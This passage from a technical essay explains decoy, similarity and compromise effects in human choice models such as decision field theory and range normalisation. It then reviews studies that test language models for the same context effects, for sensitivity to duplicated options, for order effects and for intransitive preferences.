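Similarity and attraction are hard to explain together because a new option close to A lowers A's share of choices if it is competitive but raises it if it is inferior. Tversky's 1972 model, elimination by aspects, accounts for the similarity effect but obeys regularity, so it can't produce a full attraction effect. In 1993 he and Simonson proposed a model in which each option gains from its advantages over the others. That model accounts for attraction and compromise, but Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision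 Field Theory*, proved that it can't produce the similarity effect and offered the first model that produces all three effects.

### Switching attention and inhibition between neighbours

In *multialternative decision field theory*, a buyer considers one attribute at a time and switches between attributes at random. At each moment, every option has a valence V, its value on the attribute in question minus the average value of the other options. A running preference P for each option accumulates these valences:

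P(t + 1) = S·P(t) + V(t + 1).

Here S is a matrix, unrelated to the headphones also called S. Its diagonal entries, 0.94 in the main simulations, make earlier preferences fade slowly. The other entries are negative, so a strong preference for one option lowers the preferences for the others. This inhibition is stronger between options that are close together on the graph. Roe and colleagues set it to 0.025 for neighbours and 0.001 for distant options. The buyer chooses the option with the highest preference when time runs out, or the first option whose preference reaches a threshold.

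Their example of the attraction effect uses cars. Car A scores 3 for quality and 1 for economy, car B scores 1 and 3, and the decoy D scores 2.5 and 0.5. When the buyer thinks about quality, the valences are 1.25 for A, −1.75 for B and 0.5 for D. When the buyer thinks about economy, they are −0.75 for A, 2.25 for B and −1.5 for D. If the buyer gives both attributes equal attention, the valences average 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and −0.5 for D.

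D's preference therefore sinks below zero. A negative preference multiplied by a negative connection is positive, so D raises the preference of its neighbour A, while B is too far away for its preference to rise much. With the settings above, average preferences settle at about 9.2 for A, 4.2 for B and −12.2 for D. Without inhibition, A and B would tie at 4.2. In a simulation with slightly more attention to quality, A's share rose from 55% without the decoy to 65% with it.

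The similarity effect arises because the buyer's attention switches between attributes. A and S are both ahead while the buyer thinks about quality and both behind while the buyer thinks about economy, so they split the choices that quality decides, while B gets all the choices that economy decides. In the simulation, A was chosen over B by 55% to 45% when only those two were available, but B led A by about 40% to 30% once S was added.

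The compromise effect also depends on inhibition, but in a different way. The three options have equal average valences, so none gets a lasting boost. However, the middle option is close to both extremes, so when preference for it rises, preference for both extremes falls. The extremes then tend to rise and fall together and to split their wins, the odd pattern that a random utility model would have to assume. This gives the middle option a small advantage, with 37% of choices, about four points more than an even split.

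### Loss aversion in place of negative preferences

*Loss Aversion and Inhibition in Dynamical Models of Multialternative Choice* (Usher and McClelland, 2004) argues that the boost from D is implausible. Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, and when the designers of an earlier word-recognition network let negative activations spread, suppressed units excited one another. Inhibition that depends on distance also doesn't explain some related behaviour. In one experiment, people choosing between a mug and a chocolate bar split 56% to 44%, but about 90% of those first given either object refused to swap it for the other. The distance between the mug and the chocolate is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why people prefer whichever one they own.

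Usher and McClelland therefore adapted their *leaky competing accumulator*, a model of perceptual decisions. Attention still switches between attributes, and preferences still build up and fade. But inhibition is equally strong between all options, and no activation can fall below zero. Context acts earlier, when the chooser compares each option with every other one on the current attribute. Losses count for more than equal gains (loss aversion), so an advantage of size x adds z = ln(1 + x) to an option's input, while a disadvantage of the same size subtracts z + z².

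In this example, quality and economy are measured on scales from 0 to 1. A has 0.85 for quality and 0.15 for economy, B has 0.15 and 0.85, and D has 0.80 and 0.10. Averaged over the two attributes, A loses 0.14 in its comparison with B and gains 0.05 in its comparison with D. B loses 0.14 against A and another 0.10 against D, because both are far from it and each distant option brings a large disadvantage. This leaves A about 0.14 ahead of B. D's average input is as low as B's, and D is almost never chosen because A is better on both attributes.

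The same penalty on distant rivals produces the compromise effect, because each extreme option has one very distant rival and the middle option has none. Switching attention produces the similarity effect, much as in decision field theory. Both models therefore explain all three effects, but they share a cause only for the similarity effect.

### Scaling each attribute by its range

Neurons also have an upper limit of a few hundred spikes per second. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, propose that the brain fits the values on the current menu into this limited span. In the simplest version, the worst value of an attribute gets 0, the best gets 1, and the others fall in between in proportion:

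score = (value − worst) / (best − worst).

When only A and B are available, A scores 0 for price and 1 for sound, while B scores 1 for price and 0 for sound. If both attributes have equal weight, the two options tie. Adding the decoy D, which costs $140, increases the gap between the lowest and highest prices from $60 to $80. B's $60 price advantage was the whole price range and is now three-quarters of it. A's advantage in sound still covers the full range of sound ratings, because D has the same rating as A.

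| Menu | A: price + sound | B: price + sound | D: price + sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | |
| With D at $140 | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| With D at $180 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

If the shop then runs out of D at $140, a softmax with a temperature of 0.5 gives A 62% of choices instead of 50%. If D stays in stock, the simple version scores it as highly as B, so D takes 27% of choices and A only 45%. IIA still fails, but regularity holds. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 raises A's share to 58%, so regularity fails too. In experiments, however, people rarely choose dominated decoys, so a complete model also needs to account for why they reject D.

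The simple version also doesn't produce the other two effects. With S or K on the menu instead of D, all three pairs of headphones score exactly 1. Soltani and colleagues' fuller model, in which the limits also depend on the second-best and second-worst values, produces a moderate similarity effect only when the upper and lower limits adjust differently. The advantage of their model is that it needs only the extremes of each attribute, while the two accumulator models compare every option with every other, which takes more work as the menu grows.

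The table also implies that a more distant decoy should have a larger effect. Soltani and colleagues tested this with gambles that each subject found about equally attractive. Three gambles stayed on the screen for eight seconds, then one disappeared and the subject had two seconds to choose between the others. Distant decoys had a strong effect and close ones had no significant effect. Decision field theory predicts the opposite, because inhibition weakens with distance. Roe and colleagues cite two experiments from 1991 in which the attraction effect shrank as the decoy moved away. The results may conflict because the experiments moved the decoy in different directions and by different distances, or because the decoy in Soltani and colleagues' experiment disappeared before the choice.

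### When a decoy carries useful information

All these models treat context effects as by-products of how the brain compares or represents values. Howes and colleagues argue that a person trying to choose the most valuable option should show the same effects if they can't calculate values exactly.

Suppose a buyer knows nothing about the worth of A, B and D except that A is better than D. Before the buyer learned this, all six possible rankings were equally likely. Three of them put A above D (A, B, D; A, D, B; and B, A, D), and two of those three also put A above B. The chance that A is better than B has therefore risen from 1/2 to 2/3, although the buyer has learned nothing about B. D is an irrelevant alternative in the sense that nobody should choose it, but comparing it with A gives the buyer evidence about A's worth.

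The full model applies this reasoning to gambles. The chooser makes a noisy calculation of each gamble's value and also notes which gamble has the higher probability and which has the higher prize. These comparisons also contain errors, partly independent of the errors in the calculation. The chooser then picks the gamble with the highest expected value given both kinds of information. In simulations, this chooser earned more than one who relied on the calculation alone. The attraction effect disappeared when the calculation had no noise.

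Howes and colleagues fitted the model to an experiment by psychologist Douglas Wedell. One of his problems offered an 83% chance of $12 or a 67% chance of $15, plus a decoy that was dominated by one of them. The decoy was either a 78% chance of $10 or a 62% chance of $13. In about 20% of cases, people switched to whichever gamble dominated the decoy. The fitted model matched the experiment's rates to within about 1.2 percentage points on average. It also reproduced the absence of an effect when the decoy was inferior to both gambles in its prize. The same principles also produce compromise and similarity effects.

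The argument depends on what menus are usually like. In the 2/3 example, the three values come from the same distribution, but a seller or experimenter who adds a decoy to promote A breaks that assumption. The effect also disappears in the model when high prizes almost always come with low probabilities, because every gamble is then worth nearly the same and the chooser learns little from seeing that one dominates another. A decoy effect in the laboratory could therefore come from a good rule applied to an unusual menu. Howes and colleagues suggest that the brain might carry out such a rule through accumulators and range normalisation, so their account is an alternative to the view that the effects are defects more than to any particular mechanism.

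### Why the three effects did not settle the matter

A typical experiment tests one decoy of each kind near A and one near B, which gives six numbers. Models with several adjustable settings can fit them in many ways. Roe and colleagues found that decision field theory produces all three effects over large regions of its settings. None of the experiments could observe what the models disagree about, such as whether a decoy's activation falls below zero.

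Both accumulator models imply that the attraction and compromise effects take time to develop. In line with this, the psychologist Jonathan Pettibone found that both effects were larger when people had eight seconds to view the options than when they had two. Howes and colleagues also reproduced his results by assuming that people in a hurry make more mistakes about which value is higher. In *The neural correlates of the decoy effect in decisions*, adding a decoy lengthened the average decision from 2.21 to 2.36 seconds, but a third option gives people more to read, whatever decision process they use.

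Usher and McClelland proposed several specific predictions that can distinguish the two accumulators. In decision field theory, the extremes rise and fall together, so when a person chooses one extreme, the other should be a close second. If the chosen option is immediately removed and the person must quickly choose again, they should pick the other extreme. Under loss aversion, they should pick the middle option. In decision field theory, people should also take longer to choose an extreme than the middle option, because the two extremes are nearly tied when either one leads. Finally, moving the extremes further apart should weaken the compromise effect in decision field theory and strengthen it under loss aversion.

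### A map of every decoy position

In *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020) replaced the six usual points with a grid of 100. In an online study, 233 people first estimated the monthly rent of houses from photographs. They then ranked sets of three houses, each with a new rent, by value for money. House A was cheap and modest, house B was expensive and attractive, and the third could have any of ten levels of quality and any of ten rents. Because people ranked all three houses, their preference between A and B was visible even when the third house was the best.

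The analysis covered the 189 people whose answers were clearly not random. Attraction and compromise decoys shifted preferences between A and B by about 3 to 5 percentage points, and there was no significant similarity effect. The map also showed the reverse of the attraction effect, which Dumbalska and colleagues call repulsion. A house slightly better than A pushed people from A towards B.

People with a strong attraction effect also tended to have a strong compromise effect (a correlation of 0.72) and a weak or reversed similarity effect (−0.46). In a statistical decomposition of the individual maps, a single pattern accounted for about 95% of the variance. Part of that figure may reflect participants' general preference for the expensive house, which shifts a person's whole map at once. Even so, the correlations suggest that the three effects share a cause. *A map of decoy influence in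 multialternative economic choice*, a longer version of the study, reports that only 22% of people show all three effects.

Dumbalska and colleagues reproduced the map with a model that measures each value against the average of the menu:

u = 1 / (1 + exp(−(value − average − c)/s)).

This S-shaped curve is steepest near the average (when the bias c is zero) and flat far from it, and s sets how abruptly it levels off. Suppose A has 0.8 for quality and 0.3 for economy, B has the reverse, and s is 0.1. The two tie at a total of 1. A decoy with 0.7 and 0.2 moves the average towards A on both attributes. B is now further above the average in economy, but the curve is almost flat there, so its economy score barely rises. A is now less far below the average in economy, where the curve is steeper, so its economy score rises more. The totals are 1.09 for A, 1.02 for B and 0.82 for the decoy.

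Changing c makes attraction stronger than repulsion or the reverse, and this imbalance produces compromise and similarity effects. The model therefore predicts that people whose attraction effect outweighs their repulsion effect have a larger compromise effect. The data confirmed this, with a correlation of 0.57.

In the longer version of the study, this model also fitted new trials better than range normalisation and two models that divide each value by an average. The comparison did not include decision field theory or the leaky competing accumulator, which Dumbalska and colleagues set aside for simplicity. The map is therefore strong evidence that people judge values relative to the menu, but weaker evidence about how they do it.

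### When the attraction effect weakens or reverses

Monkeys, honeybees and slime moulds have shown the attraction effect in their choices, but people sometimes don't. The effect shrinks when one of the main options is clearly better than the other. In 2014 Shane Frederick and colleagues found no effect when they replaced numbers with pictures, such as an apple, an orange and a mouldy apple. Other researchers failed to find it in choices between films. But it has appeared with bar charts and in tasks where people pick the largest of three rectangles, so numbers are not essential.

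The order of the options also matters. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reanalysis of an experiment with rectangles in a row. The attraction effect was strong in three of the six possible orders, all with the decoy next to the option it was meant to help. The effect reversed in the two orders where the competing option was between the decoy and that option. In the remaining order, with the decoy in the middle, the effect was weak or absent.

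One explanation is that people compare neighbours more often, so they notice that A dominates D only when the two are side by side. A similar argument applies to tables, where some earlier experiments found an attraction effect when the layout made it easy to compare options attribute by attribute, but none when it encouraged people to judge each option as a whole. The models above can't predict either result without further assumptions, because they start from attribute values and leave out how people read them from a display.

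Hasan and colleagues varied these factors together in an experiment with 2,293 people and six kinds of product, including laptops and paper towels. The attraction effect was robust overall. Its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or bar charts, but the layout of the table made no reliable difference. The effect of order is compatible with people comparing neighbouring options more often. The lack of a reliable layout effect counts against the idea that the attraction effect needs a display designed for comparing one attribute at a time.

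## What adding an option reveals about how a network scores its options

Psychologists never had a human subject whose decision process they already knew, so they couldn't check whether a behavioural test gives the right diagnosis. Researchers can do this check with some neural networks. A few networks score each option without access to the others, while most process the whole list together, and a good test should distinguish the two kinds. The simplest test to try is adding a copy of an option already on the list.

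### A copy of an existing option

Suppose buyers choose headphones A over headphones B 60% of the time, and the shop then lists B twice, as B and B′. Under Luce's rule, each listing has a fixed strength and is chosen in proportion to it. If A's strength is 0.6 and each listing of B has strength 0.4, A's share drops to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4), or 43%. B's total share rises from 40% to 57%, although the shop has added no new product. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. If a logit model rates "dog" and "cat" equally, adding "feline" with the same rating cuts the share of "dog" from a half to a third.

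Tversky's *elimination by aspects* makes the opposite prediction. It treats each option as a set of weighted features, or aspects. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option remains. Picking an aspect that all the options share eliminates nothing, so only the differences affect the choice. Suppose the aspects that only A has carry 60% of the remaining weight, and the other 40% is on aspects that B shares with B′, its exact copy. In 60% of choices, the chooser picks an aspect that only A has, which eliminates both B and B′. In the other 40%, the chooser eliminates A, and B and B′ split those choices evenly.

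| | P(A) | P(B) | P(B′) | ln [P(A) / P(B)] | ln [P(A) / (P(B) + P(B′))] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copy | 60% | 40% | | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Luce's rule | 43% | 29% | 29% | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Elimination by aspects | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.41 |

The last two columns give log-odds in nats, where a shift of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Under Luce's rule, adding a copy of B leaves the log-odds of A against B unchanged and lowers the log-odds of A against the two copies combined by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Under elimination by aspects, the log-odds of A against B rise by ln 2, and the log-odds of A against the two copies combined stay the same. These predictions hold for any starting shares, as long as the copy is exact.

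### Three systems on the same test

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju reported a preregistered version of this test in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (October 2026), having fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. They mainly tested Jev, a commercial model that customers reach over the internet. Jev takes a text and a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each. Most of the texts were customer messages, which Jev had to sort by purpose.

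For each message, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label that Jev rated highest. Rajput and colleagues added a third label, which was unrelated, randomly chosen, similar to A, similar to B, or a paraphrase of B. The whole study took 299,463 calls. The analysis of shifts used 647 items on which A and B each received at least 5% of the probability.

Jev gives slightly different answers to identical calls, so Rajput and colleagues ran every menu twice and subtracted the variation between repeats. They measured the remaining shifts with a root mean square so that shifts in opposite directions would not cancel out. They also tested two models of known design. Kev-4B scores each label separately and then normalises the scores. Qwen3.5-4B-Base is an ordinary language model whose prompt contained the whole list.

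| System | How it scores labels | Size of shift in A–B log-odds, one added label | Average shift, A against B, paraphrase added | Average shift, A against both, paraphrase added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | Separately | 0.01–0.03 | +0.005 | −0.56 |
| Jev | Not visible to users | 0.20–0.52 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | Whole list in the prompt | 0.70–1.10 | −0.01 | −0.43 |

The size of the shifts leads to the right diagnosis for both models of known design. Kev's odds barely moved, as expected if its scores are fixed, while Qwen's moved a great deal. Under Luce's rule, the pooled shift is −ln(1 + b′/b), where b is the original's strength and b′ is the paraphrase's. An exact copy would produce a shift of −0.69. Kev's pooled shift was smaller, at −0.56, which is what a paraphrase with three-quarters of the original's strength would produce.

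Qwen's scores depend on the list, but the average shifts don't show it. The paraphrase moved the odds towards A on some items and towards B on others, and the shifts cancelled out. On average, Qwen therefore looks much like Kev, with no change in the odds of A against B and a clear drop in the odds of A against both. An experimenter who knew only the averages could have concluded that Qwen follows Luce's rule. Human studies often report averages over people and problems, so the same error is possible there, and we have no known design to check the conclusion against.

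### What the test leaves open about the hosted model

With the paraphrase on the list, Jev's average probability for the correct label fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas Luce's rule predicts a fall to about 0.49. The result is close to what elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the probability it shared with B, whereas elimination by aspects predicts half. Jev might treat every paraphrase as a partial substitute, or it might treat some as full substitutes and others as different answers. In a quarter of items, it gave the paraphrase a higher probability than the original.

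Jev's scores can't be fixed and separate, because adding labels that Jev almost never chose still changed the odds between A and B. An unrelated news topic took at most 0.1% of the probability but shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23 nats. This contradicts Luce's rule, and it is also hard to reconcile with a random utility model with a fixed joint distribution. In such a model, a new option can only take probability from existing ones, a property called regularity, so an option with a 0.1% share can lower P(A) or P(B) by at most 0.1 percentage points. If A and B start at 70% and 30%, that changes the log-odds by less than 0.01 nats. A shift of 0.2 nats would take A to about 74% or B to about 34%. Unless a few unusual items produced most of the measured shift, adding the topic must have raised the probability of A or B, which violates regularity. Rajput and colleagues did not test regularity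 directly and leave it to future work.

The distortion also grew with the length of the list, from 0.26 nats with four labels to 1.02 nats with 255 when the extra labels were unrelated to the task. Replacing the labels with neutral names and moving their wording into a description did not reduce it. Unrelated questions in the same call had almost no effect. Rajput and colleagues conclude that Jev probably encodes all the options of a question together, but they stress that this is an inference from behaviour, and several designs would fit. Jev could process the whole list as Qwen does and still be steadier because of its training, so its place between the two comparison models doesn't mean that its design is halfway between theirs.

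Dependence on the list also has benefits. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label, the odds became almost perfectly stable, but Jev picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. Howes and colleagues similarly argued that people gain information by comparing options when their direct judgements are noisy.

### How two scoring units can produce a decoy effect

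Under a single softmax over fixed scores, adding an option can't raise an existing option's share, a property called regularity. An average of several such softmaxes can violate regularity only if the weights of the average change when the new option is added, because the existing option's share falls in each softmax.

*Consideration Circuits* (Xiao and Jia, 2026) describes choice models that work this way. Xiao and Jia built these circuits to predict choices and did not find them inside a language model. Each unit is a multinomial logit. In the smallest relevant circuit, two source units each use their own weights to assign probabilities to the products on the menu. Each then passes on an average of the products' features, weighted by those probabilities. A third unit applies a softmax to the two averages to determine how much each source unit counts in the final choice.

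In Xiao and Jia's example, product 1 has quality 8 and costs $100, while product 2 has quality 9 and costs $140. The decoy is worse than product 2 on both quality and price, with quality 8.5 at $145. They fitted the model so that adding the decoy raises product 2's share from 50% to 60%.

| Menu | Weight of unit 1 | Weight of unit 2 | Product 2's share in unit 1 | Product 2's share in unit 2 | Product 2's final share |
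|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without decoy | 52.1% | 47.9% | 4.2% | 99.9% | 50% |
| With decoy | 41.3% | 58.7% | 3.7% | 99.6% | 60% |

Adding the decoy necessarily lowers product 2's probability a little in both units. If the weights on the two units had stayed the same, product 2's final share would have dropped to 49.6%. But unit 1, which mostly favours product 1, gives 11.6% of its probability to the decoy. This raises the average price unit 1 passes on from about $102 to $107, while the average quality rises only from 8.04 to 8.10. The third unit favours quality and penalises price, so it scores unit 1 lower and gives unit 2 more weight.

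No step in this process compares the decoy with product 2. An experimenter who saw the effect might reasonably but wrongly conclude that this model had detected that product 2 dominates the decoy. However, Xiao and Jia adjusted six weights to match three independent shares, so the example shows that such a mechanism is possible, but not how common it is.

A much harder version of the compromise effect requires a model to choose product 1 over product 3 and product 2 over product 3, but to choose product 3 when all three are available. If ε is the largest allowed probability of a wrong answer, the model must choose product 3 with probability at least 1 − ε from the full menu and at most ε from either pair. Under regularity, a model can't choose product 3 more often from the full menu than from a pair, so 1 − ε can't exceed ε. Every random utility model with a fixed joint distribution therefore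 has an error of at least one-half, and Luce's rule has an error of at least about 0.59.

Models with two levels, like the one in the decoy example, can make the error ε arbitrarily small, but only with very large weights, whose required size grows in proportion to ln(1/ε)/ε. With a third level, the required size grows only in proportion to ln(1/ε), and five units are enough. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes weights about 15 times larger with two levels, but only 1.5 times larger with three. In the two-level model, a source unit that favours product 3 passes on almost the same average from every menu, so the final unit has to amplify tiny differences between these averages. An intermediate level can enlarge those differences before they reach the final unit. On two sets of real hotel searches, moving from two levels to three also improved predictions more than adding connections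 did.

### What this implies for transformers

Attention heads also form weighted averages, and later layers can use those averages to change what they weight. The three-unit model can already produce a decoy effect, and a transformer with dozens of layers has far more components. A context effect in a language model therefore rules out a fixed score for each option that is independent of the other options, but it rules out very few other mechanisms.

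Measuring more menus slightly narrows the possible explanations. In Zhang and colleagues' decomposition, the similarity effect corresponds to one option lowering the score of a similar one. The compromise effect corresponds to two extreme options jointly raising the score of the option between them, beyond what each contributes alone. Comparing the full menu with every smaller menu can show whether an effect needs two other options at once. It can't show which part of the network combines them, and the decomposition ignores the order of the options, which matters a lot in a prompt.

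A study from November 2026 comes closer to the inside of the network. Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, designed an output layer that corrects for duplicates. It compares the network's final vectors for the options and gives each option a crowd size c, which is 1 for an option unlike any other and 6 for each of six exact copies. It then subtracts ln c from the option's logit before the softmax:

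P(i) = exp(z(i)/T − ln c(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)/T − ln c(j)).

If an option appears c times, subtracting ln c from each copy's score divides each copy's weight by c. Six exact copies together then count as one option, and every other option keeps the probability it had before the copies were added. Elimination by aspects predicts the same result for the duplicate test, but this output layer neither eliminates options nor selects aspects. Researchers relying on a behavioural test could therefore attribute the result to the wrong process, even when that process's predictions fit perfectly.

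Ahmmed and Tuhin tested the layer on models that handle the options in different ways. They used 100 customer-service questions with four possible answers each, then added five paraphrases of one wrong answer. Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD scores each answer as a separate continuation of the question, so the answers can't influence one another before the softmax. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 57% after the paraphrases were added, and the layer raised it to 74%. With only three paraphrases, the layer raised accuracy from 63% to 87%.

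In Laya-421M, every answer can attend to every other answer in all 24 layers. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 56%, and the new layer made no difference. On 32 questions that Laya had answered correctly before, a paraphrased copy of a wrong answer now had a higher logit than the correct answer, by 1.19 nats on average. Subtracting ln 6, or 1.79 nats, from the copies' logits alone would have corrected most of these errors. But the correct answer's vector had also become similar to those of the other answers. On these questions, the average crowd size was 6.6 for the correct answer and 5.2 for the copies, so the layer penalised the correct answer more.

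Ahmmed and Tuhin then blocked attention between the answers and trained small additions to the network to compensate. Accuracy with five paraphrases rose from 56% to 74%, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly, and on a second dataset the gain was only three points. Without paraphrases, the blocked network's accuracy was 78%, compared with 88% for the original. As with Jev's yes-or-no questions, comparing the options seems to help on ordinary lists.

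These results support distinguishing crowding in the softmax from interference through attention. The evidence is partly indirect, because the models also differ in size and training, and the repair to Laya combined blocked attention with new training. A third model, Jeva-4B, also combines information across options and was unaffected by the output layer. But it answered only about 30% of questions correctly before paraphrases were added, so its failure is hard to interpret.

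### Context effects in language models

All of those tests used questions with a correct answer. Researchers have also found all the main context effects in choices between options with different strengths, which are closer to the human experiments. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted Huber, Payne and Puto's product choices for instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests. Each problem offered two brands described by price and quality, with or without a third brand that was worse than one of them.

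Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters. In one problem, two candidates for a nursing job had experience in two equally important skills. One had three years in the first and six in the second, and the other had the reverse. The decoy was a third candidate with one year less than one of them in each skill. Compared with the two-candidate menu, adding the decoy raised the share of the candidate who dominated it for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4, which violates regularity. Warning the models about the decoy effect in the prompt did not remove it.

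Valkanova and Yordanov also varied the decoy's qualifications across the whole range, much as Dumbalska and colleagues did with houses. Decoys made the models more likely to choose the candidate who dominated them, and GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect. With one male and one female candidate, changing the decoy's pronoun from "his" to "her" significantly changed the size of the decoy's effect in GPT-3.5. The accumulator models of human choice can't produce this change from skill ratings alone. The pronoun may act as another feature on which candidates can be similar.

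*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) has since reported similarity, attraction, compromise and repulsion effects in several GPT models, though the models' maps of decoy positions differed somewhat from human ones. Simulated consumers may show weaker effects. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave language models real people's answers to more than 500 questions and asked the models to respond as those people would. Across 19 studies, the simulated answers correlated only weakly with the real ones, at about 0.20 on average. The simulated people were also too rational, which was one of five distortions the paper identified.

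An option can influence a choice even when it isn't on the current menu. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo choose repeatedly between slot machines in fixed pairs, with every past payout written in the prompt. They then offered new pairs, including one that matched a machine that paid $18 on average and had been the better of its original pair against a machine that paid $21 but had been the worse of its pair. GPT-4 Turbo chose the $21 machine only 17% of the time. When the prompt stated after each round how much more one machine had paid than the other, the figure fell to 3%.

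It rose to 97% when the model first had to estimate each machine's average payout. The prompt contained the necessary numbers even without this step, so the bias did not come from missing information. But the model may have computed the averages only because the prompt asked for them, and writing them down added text that the later choice could draw on. The result therefore doesn't show that the model had already computed the averages and failed to use them.

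More recent models still violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), although the violations may have little effect on what they choose. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. The models almost always rejected an investment that was worse than another in both respects. Adding such an investment still changed how strongly they preferred one of the other two, as adding a label that was almost never chosen did with Jev. The models usually still preferred the same investment, and their choice changed only when the two were nearly tied.

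Buchanan and Foster treat the logits as directly observed utilities in a random utility model, but their results show that this interpretation holds only for one menu at a time.

### Decoys at the beginning and end of the list

The position of an option can matter as much as its content. *Maya a1* (2026) cites a note in Laya's code that five identical options received logits spread by 3.59 nats, which makes one copy about 36 times as likely as another. Valkanova and Yordanov also found strong effects of order and labels, and averaged over all six orders of the three candidates to cancel them out. Averaging is a sensible way to measure the size of a decoy effect, but it discards evidence about the mechanism.

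*Causal masking* prevents a token from attending to later tokens, so a decoy D at the end of the menu can influence the choice only at its own position or later. If D comes first, the vectors at A's description can already reflect that A is better than D. If the decoy has an effect only when it comes first, that would suggest that it changes how the network represents A. An equally strong effect in both orders would suggest that the network compares the options later.

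*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested the effects of causal masking with reading-comprehension questions instead of decoys. It gave 21 language models a passage, a question and four possible answers. Accuracy averaged 69% when the passage came first and 55% when it came after the question and answers, about the same as with no passage. The order made almost no difference in models where every token can attend to every other.

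Patching supports the same explanation. Ok and Lee took the activations at the answer options from runs with the passage first and inserted them into runs with the passage last. Accuracy rose by 6 percentage points, closing about 40% of the gap. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8 points. So the tested models could not fully compensate at later positions for information that was missing when they processed the options. When Ok and Lee blocked attention from the options to a passage that came first, accuracy fell to 42%, well below the 55% for a passage at the end. The blocking therefore probably disrupted more than access to the passage.

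If decoys work similarly, they should have a larger effect early in the list. In Rajput and colleagues' study, the paraphrase of B shifted Jev's log-odds by 0.57 nats when listed first and 0.36 when listed last, and a label similar to B shifted them by 0.18 and 0.10. Unrelated labels showed no clear difference. The pattern fits causal masking, but the evidence is weak because Jev's design is not visible and these labels drew probability away from B without making any option look better by comparison.

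The test must also control for adjacency, since people show a stronger attraction effect when the decoy (D) is next to the option it favours (A). The orders D, A, B and A, D, B both put D next to A, but only in D, A, B can the decoy affect how the network processes A's description. A's position also differs between the two orders, so the researcher would compare each with a control menu that replaces D, in the same position, with an option that isn't a decoy.

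No published study appears to have traced a decoy effect through a language model, either by finding a circuit for it or by patching activations between menus with and without the decoy. With the decoy, D, at the end of the list, patching A's description would have no effect. With D at the beginning, the same patch could separate the two explanations. If it reproduced most of the decoy's effect, the network would have changed its representation of A before it reached B. If it reproduced little of the effect and patching the answer position reproduced most of it, the network would be combining the options only after processing all three.

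## Intransitive choices and the search for a single preference scale

Even when choosing between two options at a time, a model can be inconsistent by picking A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of fixed scores can produce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than itself. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) conclude that several language models choose as if they held more than one ranking of the same items. Yet Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a direction in a model's activations that works much like a single preference scale. These findings may conflict, depending on what produces the cycles.

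### Three sources of cycles

Random answers are the simplest source of intransitive choices. Suppose a model finds three jokes equally funny and answers each comparison by chance. The three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles, so a cycle occurs 25% of the time. If the model finds some jokes funnier than others, repeating the comparisons makes accidental cycles rare.

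Cycles can also come from comparing options one attribute at a time, as the headphone buyer in the first section did by paying for better sound whenever the extra cost was under $80. Amos Tversky studied such cycles in 1969 with five gambles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00, the second an 8/24 chance of $4.75, and so on to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Spinners showed the chances without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, and people could choose by payoff. The difference in chances between the first and last gambles was obvious and could outweigh the extra dollar. From 18 students, Tversky picked eight who seemed inclined to choose this way, and several did so repeatedly in further tests.

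The third source is averaging over several rankings, each consistent on its own, as with the buyer in the first section whose ranking changed from day to day. Suppose a model judges jokes by wordplay in 40% of runs, by surprise in 30% and by subject in 30%, and each standard gives a different ranking.

| Ranking | Share of runs | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | A | B | A |
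| B, C, A | 30% | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 30% | A | C | C |
| All runs | 100% | A, 70% | B, 70% | C, 60% |

Each run is consistent, but the overall choices form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues trace this problem to Ramon Llull, who noticed it in church elections in the thirteenth century, and to the Marquis de Condorcet, who later formalised it as a paradox of voting.

The choice rates contain some evidence about which source is at work. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". In any mixture of rankings, therefore,

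P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The sum in the example is exactly 2. A perfectly consistent chooser who compares attributes makes all three choices every time, which gives a sum of 3, so a strong cycle rules out a mixture. A weak cycle doesn't rule out attribute comparison, because a less consistent chooser can also have a sum below 2. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that with more than five options, choices can satisfy the inequality for every set of three and still fit no mixture. They also note that human choices have generally been found to be transitive under suitable models of random variation.

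### Fitting one utility to every outcome

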